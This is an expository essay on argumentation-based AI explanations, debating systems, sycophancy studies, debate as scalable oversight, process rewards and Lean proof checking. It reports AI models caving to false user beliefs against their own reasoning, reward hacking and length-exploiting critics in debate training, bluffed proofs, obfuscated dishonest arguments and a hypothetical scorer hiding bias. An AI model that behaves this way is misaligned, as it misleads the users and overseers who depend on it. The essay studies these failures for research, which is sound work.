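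Even with this guarantee, a correction may have no effect. If one attacker of a claim already has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 and further attackers change nothing. An alternative rule, the quadratic energy model, avoids this problem but was slightly less accurate in the experiments. More importantly, the guarantee covers the direction of a change, not whether the change is right. In one of the researchers' examples, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changes the verdict from false to true. A user with a mistaken belief could move a correct verdict in the wrong direction just as reliably.

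*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. Users can change the scores with sliders, add supporters and attackers, and upload documents for the model to use. To avoid overloading people, the site generates at most two layers of arguments, with up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. It can still generate 72 arguments about one claim.

### Corrections that last

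If a doctor corrects an ArgLLM's arguments about one patient, the model will write new ones for the next patient and may repeat the mistake. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, addressed this with ArgEval, which prepares its arguments before it sees any patient. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour:

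1. A language model read four clinical guidelines and listed the treatments in them. The researchers kept nine common ones.
2. For each treatment, a model wrote general arguments for and against, scored them, and stated which patients each argument applied to.
3. For each patient, the model only extracted facts such as age and the location of the tumour. The program then removed the arguments that didn't apply, and DF-QuAD scored each treatment.

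Some versions also gave the model a list of critical questions, a standard way in argumentation research to find the weak points of a type of argument. One question was whether the patient had any contraindications. Adding the questions raised the share of recommendations that matched the correct labels from 69% to 80% in one version but lowered it from 85% to 70% in another.

The researchers then tried correcting the system. It had ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and an intensive course of radiotherapy, too highly for one patient. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about that radiotherapy course and reworded two descriptions so that the model would treat a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as ruling out surgery. Across all 360 simulated patients, the match rate rose from 80% to 88%.

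This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other patients, but weaker evidence of accuracy. Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a version with room for improvement, and asking the same model directly had already given a match rate of 88%, though that took about ten times as much generated text. Corrections also have to be right, because a wrong one will affect every future patient too.

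### Better arguments and better scores

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined arguments from several models. Three small models each wrote up to three arguments about a claim, and the larger GPT-4o mini scored them all. When GPT-4o mini also scored the claim, the two-layer version got 84% right on TruthfulClaim, 80% on StrategyClaim and 73% on MedClaim. Without arguments, GPT-4o mini got 80%, 79% and 76%. The weaker models' arguments therefore raised accuracy slightly on general questions and lowered it on medical ones, perhaps because the small models knew less medicine.

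Pooling arguments also risks counting the same point twice, as with the stomach objection. MArgE can merge arguments with similar meanings, but doing so lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point on average, so repetition did no obvious harm on these datasets.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, instead trained models to write and score the arguments. DF-QuAD is smooth enough for a program to calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the verdict, and to adjust the scoring model accordingly. Separately, the researchers rewarded the argument-writing model when its arguments led to correct verdicts. The claim always starts at 0.5, and the system answers "uncertain" if the final strength is between one third and two thirds. Under that rule, attaching the contraindication in one place would give "false",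 at 0.24, and attaching it in the other would give "uncertain", at 0.42.

On a set of 750 claims, the best trained scorer raised accuracy from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 66% of a model trained to give the verdict directly. On real-world claims from another dataset, the same scorer raised accuracy from 41% to 46%, below the best direct method's 49%. Training the argument writer helped much less.

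### Are these systems faithful by construction?

Freedman and colleagues call the explanations in their 2026 system "faithful by construction", and they made much the same case for ArgLLMs:

1. A chain of thought may not match what produced the answer, and experiments have found that it can leave out factors that mattered.
2. In these systems, a fixed calculation produces the verdict, and its only inputs are the arguments, the relations between them and their scores.
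3. So the graph of arguments is a full record of what determined the verdict, as the rules in a decision tree are.

This is true of the last stage, which anyone can check with a calculator. But an opaque model wrote the arguments and assigned the scores, and the graph doesn't record why. The model may in effect have reached an answer first and scored the arguments to fit it.

The bank in Norvig's example blames missing collateral when the real reason is skin colour. If it used an ArgLLM, the model could score the argument "this applicant has too little collateral" at 0.9 for dark-skinned applicants and 0.5 for light-skinned applicants with the same finances. Every graph would show collateral as the reason, and every calculation would be correct, but skin colour would decide who got a loan.

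The published results give some support to this worry. In the first ArgLLM experiments, GPT-4o mini did almost as well by stating its confidence in each claim as it did when it added a layer of arguments to that score. In MArgE, letting the scorer rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. So when a model scores the claim, much of the system's accuracy seems to come from a single number that no argument explains. That number is also hard to overturn, since a claim that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.5 unless the combined attack exceeds the combined support by more than 0.44.

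An example in the paper that introduced ArgLLMs tests the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. For DF-QuAD to give that result, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

Starting every claim at 0.5 removes this problem, but the scores of the arguments can still hide a judgment about the claim. The 2026 training experiments tested whether models gave better arguments higher scores. GPT-5 wrote sets of arguments in descending order of quality, and the researchers measured how well each scorer reproduced the order, with 1 as perfect agreement. The untrained model scored 0.88, while the trained scorer with the best accuracy on the 750 claims scored 0.71. Further training on ranking and consistency raised that scorer's agreement to 0.92 but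 cut its accuracy on those claims from 68% to 58%. A second scorer, trained on different arguments, lost no accuracy from the same further training. A score of 0.9 beside an argument may therefore be only a number that tends to produce correct verdicts, although a reader will naturally take it to mean that the argument is strong.

In one passage Freedman and colleagues use a narrower term, "procedural faithfulness", and that seems the right description. The verdict really does come from the procedure on display. Whether the arguments and scores reflect what influenced the model is a separate question, and several kinds of evidence would help to answer it:

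- **Changing the input.** If someone changes only an applicant's skin colour, the scores should stay the same. If someone deletes an allergy from the notes, any argument that cites it should disappear.
- **Rewording the arguments.** The 2026 experiments did test this. When GPT-5 paraphrased an argument, the untrained model's scores typically varied by about 0.11, and the most consistent trained scorer's by about 0.07. That is enough to decide a close case.
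- **Setting the scores in advance.** ArgEval fixes its scores before a patient arrives, so the model can't adjust them to suit that patient. It could still misread the patient's details, and its general arguments could still be biased, but people can inspect nine sets of arguments once instead of a new set for every patient.
- **Linking arguments to sources.** Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every argument should point to the passage it came from. This would expose invented facts, though it would not explain the scores.

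MArgE uses a different model to score the arguments, which makes it harder for the model that wrote them to favour its own side, but the scoring model is just as opaque.

Faithfulness also matters less if a person takes over the argument. A doctor who checks each reason against the notes and sets the scores herself has a justification she can defend, whatever led the model to write the first draft. This is close to what Ferrucci wanted. This only works if she does the checking, and Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments takes longer than working without them.

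## Arguing in ordinary language and answering objections

An argument graph comes with a formula for working out how each objection affects the conclusion, but ordinary argument does not. Suppose the doctor reads the recommendation of doxycycline and says, "But she's flying to Spain on Friday." The objection is reasonable, but the doctor has left out its premises. The system has to work out that Spain is sunny, that the patient will probably be outdoors, and that doxycycline makes skin burn more easily in the sun. Then it has to decide whether to suggest another antibiotic or a strong sun cream, and the doctor is the only judge of its reply.

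AI researchers had often measured progress with games such as chess and Go. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, give four reasons why debating is harder for a machine:

- A game has a clear winner, so a program can play many games and learn from the results. A debate often has no clear winner.
- The moves in a game are well defined, and a program can often calculate how good each one is. Nobody can list everything a debater might say next.
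- A program can win at Go with moves that no person understands. It can hardly win over an audience with an argument that the audience can't follow.
- Researchers could train many game programs on huge collections of recorded games. They had no comparable collection of debates.

### Project Debater

Slonim and his team at IBM began work on a debating machine, Project Debater, in 2012. After hearing the motion, each side had 15 minutes to prepare. It then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. The machine produced its speeches in four stages:

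1. To find evidence, it searched about 400 million newspaper articles, which IBM had split into sentences and indexed in advance. Neural networks picked out sentences that made a claim or gave evidence about the motion, and classified each as for or against.
2. For stock arguments, it used a library of texts that people had written or edited. In many debates about banning something, for example, a speaker can argue that a ban creates a black market. The library also held quotations, analogies and replies to the stock arguments.
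3. To prepare rebuttals, it listed claims that the opponent might make and found a response to each. It then converted the opponent's speech to text and looked for the claims on its list.
4. To assemble a speech, it removed repetitive arguments, grouped the rest by theme, chose a varied selection and fitted them into a template.

So the machine could answer only objections it had anticipated, or those in which the opponent used a word such as "harmful" for which IBM had written a stock reply. It would probably have had no answer to the remark about Spain. Rebuttals made up only about 11% of the words in its speeches.

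The machine first debated in public in February 2019, against the champion debater Harish Natarajan, on whether to subsidise preschool. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. Natarajan won, according to Nature Asia, but the vote was a poor measure of who argued better. Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with the machine's side, so it could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over as much as 87%.

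For a fairer test, the IBM team had people rate opening speeches on 78 motions without knowing who or what had written them. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system, including a version of the early language model GPT-2, and somewhat lower than human experts. Other raters read two of its speeches with a human opponent's speech in between. On 50 of the 78 motions, they agreed on average that its performance was decent. "Decent" is a low bar, and the rating doesn't show that the machine answered the opponent's points.

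Its worst mistakes came from misidentifying what a debate was about. For a motion on increasing the use of artificial insemination, it found arguments about livestock. When arguing against subsidising athletes, it listed ways sport damages their health, which has little to do with subsidies.

### What language models changed

Language models soon handled the whole task, which Slonim and colleagues had presumed no single trained system could readily do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of a question from written instructions alone, and replied to whatever the other side had just said. A language model needs no list of expected objections, and it can usually supply the missing premises about Spain. However, it can also write a convincing piece of evidence that has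 no source, whereas Project Debater took much of its evidence from newspaper sentences that someone could look up.

A model that can write an argument can't necessarily analyse one. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks covering five skills, and tested ten open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The table gives GPT-4.1's results when it got only instructions, when it also got four worked examples, and when it had to think step by step. The first four rows use F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the items in each category and rarely puts the wrong items there. A perfect score is 1.

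| Skill | Example of a task | Instructions only | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments | Decide whether one statement supports or attacks another | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Identifying perspectives | Decide whether a claim is for or against a proposal | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Judging quality | Pick the better of two arguments | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Analysing reasoning | Name the fallacy in an argument | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
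| Writing arguments | Write a counterargument | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The high scores for writing are not comparable with the others because they measure how close the model's text is in meaning to a text in the dataset. A bad argument on the right subject can still score quite high. When people rated counterarguments by four smaller models on a scale from 1 to 5, the best model scored about 3.5 for countering the original argument but only 2.7 for relevance.

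Results also varied widely within a single skill. When given examples, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.91 at choosing which of two unstated warrants connected a reason to a claim, and 0.87 at spotting personal attacks. It scored 0.51 at naming which of 13 fallacies a sentence contained, and only 0.08 at finding and labelling fallacies in election debates, where an answer counted only if it marked exactly the right stretch of text.

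Thinking step by step often made models worse at analysing reasoning. In one test sentence, a student claimed to deserve an A for studying during a grandmother's funeral and passing up a heart transplant. The reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B included the right answer, appeal to emotion, but continued through other fallacies until it reached the length limit. The model failed to finish 78% of the reasoning tasks, so the limit partly explains its low scores on them. All eleven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

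### Why raters disagree about quality

Researchers get their "correct" answers about argument quality from people. Some ask raters to grade an argument or choose the better of two. Others take successive versions of a claim from a debating website and assume the later version is better. A widely used scheme that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017 separates three aspects of quality. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Rhetorical quality depends on whether the argument persuades, and dialectical quality on whether it helps people settle the question, for instance by dealing with the main objections.

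Raters can disagree because they give these aspects different weights, or because they know different things. "The guideline recommends doxycycline" is a strong argument to a junior doctor, but a weaker one to a specialist who knows that the trials behind the guideline included nobody like the patient being treated, though neither doctor is misreading it. Ajjour and colleagues also note that quality often depends on the audience, so a single correct grade may not exist.

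That doesn't explain all the low scores. In 3,000 comparisons, the model Mistral-22B answered "better" rather than "worse" 89% of the time, which shows a clear bias towards one word. A builder who wants a model to choose the best of several arguments should therefore repeat the comparison with the order reversed, and specify which audience the argument is for.

### Giving way and refusing to budge

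A system that answers objections can abandon a correct answer just because the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy, or it can defend a wrong answer against a good objection. Fixing one of these faults can easily make the other worse.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both in four small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and after each answer the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This contains no new information about the question, so the sensible response is to check the answer again. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model got right at first, *k* the share of those right answers that it then abandoned, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that it corrected. The challenge changes the model's accuracy by

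(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

and so improves it only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

The limit on reply length made a large difference. With at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy barely changed. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. It had got 66% of the questions right at first, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 = 5.7 percentage points. But the models that Lee tested with the longer limit still failed to correct 50% to 66% of their wrong answers.

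Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal numbers to make it hold to its answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, this cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, so the main effect was to make the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight larger models with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user pushed a particular answer three times. The models ended up adopting a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where disproving it meant combining at least four clues. The figure was 48% when disproving the answer took 12 or 16 clues. On personal choices, which have no correct answer, the models endorsed what the user wanted 77% of the time.

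When models gave in on hard puzzles, it was mostly on ones they could rarely solve. They gave in 35.5% of the time on those, compared with 3.5% on puzzles they could usually solve. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also took the test with reasoning set to its maximum. They then solved nearly all the puzzles and equations, and never adopted a wrong answer to any of them.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), however, suggests that better reasoning will not solve sycophancy. In this test, a language model played a user who sincerely believed something false and thought up a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 turns. The model being tested was counted as collapsed if it stated the false belief as a general truth. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed, including between two and eight per model in which even its first reply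 failed to give the correct position.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on turn 12. Its reasoning text described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but the reply contained no correction. Tang and colleagues examined the cases where a model gave in and its reasoning was readable. In 50% to 89% of them, depending on the model, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so the model hadn't given in out of ignorance.

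The length of the conversations alone cannot explain the gap between 1.3% and these figures, since many models in SPINE collapsed within five turns. The questions were also different, and a user who responds to each reply is harder to resist than one who follows a script. The two studies disagree about emotional appeals. Tang and colleagues found that models weakened most often after them, but the simulated user chose when to make them, perhaps when a model was already wavering. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of wording better by trying different kinds of pressure on the same questions, and they found that emotional appeals worked no better than repeating the claim.

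So a changed recommendation gives the doctor only weak evidence that the first one was wrong. If she says "Surely amoxicillin is better?" and the system agrees, she may have learned only that it tends to agree. She will learn more by asking it to compare the two drugs without revealing which she prefers, and by giving it time to reason.

### Did human reasoning evolve for arguing?

People have their own version of this problem. They tend to defend their own arguments too readily, while being good at finding faults in other people's. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered an explanation in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011):

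1. People benefit from what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners need to be careful whom they believe.
2. Giving reasons lets a speaker convince a careful listener, and examining reasons lets the listener accept good information without having to trust the speaker.
3. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should look mainly for arguments on their own side, and judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.
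4. They should also reason better in a group that disagrees than alone.

The evidence for the last two points is fairly good. In one logic puzzle, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of groups. In a later experiment by Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche and the choice-blindness researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, people wrote arguments and then judged what they thought were someone else's, but one was their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when its conclusion was wrong.

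Critics mostly accept such findings but doubt the evolutionary explanation. The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied in the commentary *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* that people also reason alone, for example to plan a journey or imagine what would happen if a plan failed, and that these abilities would have been useful to our ancestors even if they never had to convince anyone. A simpler explanation for group success on the card puzzle is that one member finds the answer and can easily show the others why it is right. When an answer can't be demonstrated this way, a group may just follow its most confident member.

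Someone building a machine can use the division of labour, in which one party argues for an answer and another has a motive to find fault with it. The evolutionary claim matters little for this purpose.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person who knows less than either decides who wins. During training, the winner gets a reward. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that honesty would be the best strategy.

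The debate needn't cover everything. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of software. One system writes it, and a second says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function's steps, the second disputes one step that relies on a standard library, and the first cites the library's manual. The second replies that the manual describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to check the version number.

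Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised form of this game, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle far harder problems than the judge could alone. They also tried a toy version in which debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. A classifier that saw six pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time with one.

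The results with language models are more mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges got 76% right after a debate, compared with 48% without one, and human judges got 88%, compared with 60%. But much of this gain may have come from debaters quoting passages that the judges couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) added tasks such as mathematics and coding in which nothing was hidden from the judges. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

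Both teams also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which summarizes these and earlier experiments, judges are less accurate with one adviser than with a debate when researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. This condition is harsh because an adviser free to choose would usually pick the right answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this condition by letting one model propose its own solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree.

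Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it could summarise the critic instead. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing two things before relying on a critic: whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks what it says.

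Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. This is progress for people who began with misconceptions, but guessing would have scored 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

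Cooperation between models may work better than competition. In 10 of 12 comparisons in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges answered more accurately when two models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when two models debated.

Debate was originally meant as a training method, but most of these experiments used models that nobody had trained to debate. A model rewarded by a weaker judge tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an answer key reached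 77.3%.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also limits how well the critic can explain a subtle mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a deeper problem when they had people debate physics questions. In *Debate update*, they report that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no way to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

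A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims 8,051 is prime and splits the claim in two: no number from 2 to 45 divides it, and no number from 46 to 89 does. (Checking up to 89 is enough because any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 89.7.) The honest debater does the division, challenges the second half, and soon shows the judge that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

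Now suppose the number is RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and which nobody has factored. The quick test still shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that one half of the dishonest argument is false. But the honest debater can't tell which half without factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits that half again, and so on, until the judge sees a claim such as "none of these ten numbers divides it". That claim is almost certainly true, so the dishonest debater wins.

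The honest debater can protest that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees one debater who trusts the argument and another who says it contains a flaw but can't point to it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater chooses a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to "prove" almost anything.

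Writing out the whole argument for inspection doesn't solve the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply by changing the critic's job. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

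1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims. The estimator states how likely it thinks the answer is.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach something that a person can judge directly.
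5. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one. Later rounds count for more.

Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and has a person check it, then nine times out of ten it gains 0.1 points, and once in ten it loses 0.9. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw from both sides.

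Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can hold any dishonest prover to a low average score. An honest prover can also guarantee itself a positive score, but only under the assumptions that it can correctly answer every subclaim it uses and that the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small.

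If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies. A chain of 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that one is wrong. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. If an honest prover can find only a fragile argument, the protocol rejects it even when the answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

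The guarantees also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computing effort contains the factor 2³ᵍ, where *g* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Splitting into fewer parts means more rounds, and an honest prover's guaranteed score shrinks with every round. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, that score is only 1/4,096 of a point, which would be hard to detect in training. An early version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly, which a revision dated July 2026 corrects.

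A long mathematical proof is usually fragile in this sense, because one false step can ruin it. Someone has to check every step unless they can find a sturdier argument for the same result.

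## Checking that each step follows

Checking a machine's final answer is much cheaper than checking every step behind it, but a right answer can hide wrong steps. Suppose a child who weighs 20 kg needs 50 mg of amoxicillin per kilogram each day, split into two doses, and the syrup contains 50 mg per millilitre. The correct calculation is:

1. 20 × 50 = 1,000 mg a day
2. 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 mg per dose
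3. 500 ÷ 50 = 10 ml per dose

Now suppose an AI system forgets to split the daily amount and also misreads the syrup's strength as 100 mg per millilitre. It calculates 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 ml. One mistake doubled the dose and the other halved it, so the answer is right. If the next child needs the same daily amount in three doses, the same mistakes no longer cancel. The system still calculates 10 ml, but the child should get about 6.7 ml.

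### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

People who train models face a similar choice. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a program can calculate it from an answer key. A process reward requires a person or another model to judge whether each step is right. An outcome reward would be the same for both amoxicillin calculations, so training would reinforce both.

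In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used school math problems to compare feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone. Both produced about the same rate of wrong final answers. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback. Among solutions with the right answer, their method reduced the share containing a reasoning error to 3.4%, from 14.0% with the previous best method.

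For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder competition problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, and had each pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at a problem. The model trained on step labels scored each attempt by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was right. Its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other model's. This is evidence that judging steps helps to find right answers, but these figures don't measure how often the chosen reasoning was correct.

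Process rewards have drawbacks too. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists them among its failed attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was right, and a model can learn to exploit whatever judges it. Outcome rewards largely avoid these problems when there is an answer key, but a proof has none, because the argument itself has to be judged.

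In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade AI solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a quarter of the points and every other model got less than 5%, although some of them were close to the best human contestants in competitions that ask only for a numerical answer. The models typically claimed to have proved the result even when their proofs were wrong. When the researchers asked models to grade the solutions, the models gave up to 20 times as many points as the experts did.

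In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later that year, DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward another model that wrote them. This made it possible to judge reasoning on problems without an answer key. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

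Olympiad proofs are short enough for experts to grade by reading. AI systems now also write proofs that would take experts months to read, and mathematicians increasingly rely on software to check these.

### What Lean checks

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that mathematicians never submit proofs in this form. They leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and sometimes the reader fills in a step that is false.

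Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A human or an AI can build the proof with any tools. Lean turns the result into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, regardless of who wrote the proof. In the proof that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, the kernel checks that 2*a* + 2*b* equals 2(*a* + *b*) according to the rules of arithmetic. If the author had written 2(*a* + *b* + 1) instead, the kernel would reject the proof.

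New proofs in Lean can use the nearly 300,000 theorems already in its main library, Mathlib (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such languages by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Using AI to do this translation, called autoformalisation, became practical in 2026. Hales reports that Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

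### Buzzard's four questions

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains what to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
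4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Checking that a Lean statement matches the original theorem takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though nobody could prove it.

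A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one when stating Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, his version required their sum minus the even number to equal 0. Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, since it proves the statement in the file, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

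Some statements are very long once their definitions are included. The classification of finite simple groups sorts the basic building blocks of finite groups into a precise list. The Lean statement of it that the company Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups (those that belong to no infinite family), which Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would often make the list false and so impossible to prove, but the proof wouldn't be reassuring if a mistake had made the statement easy to prove.

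In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

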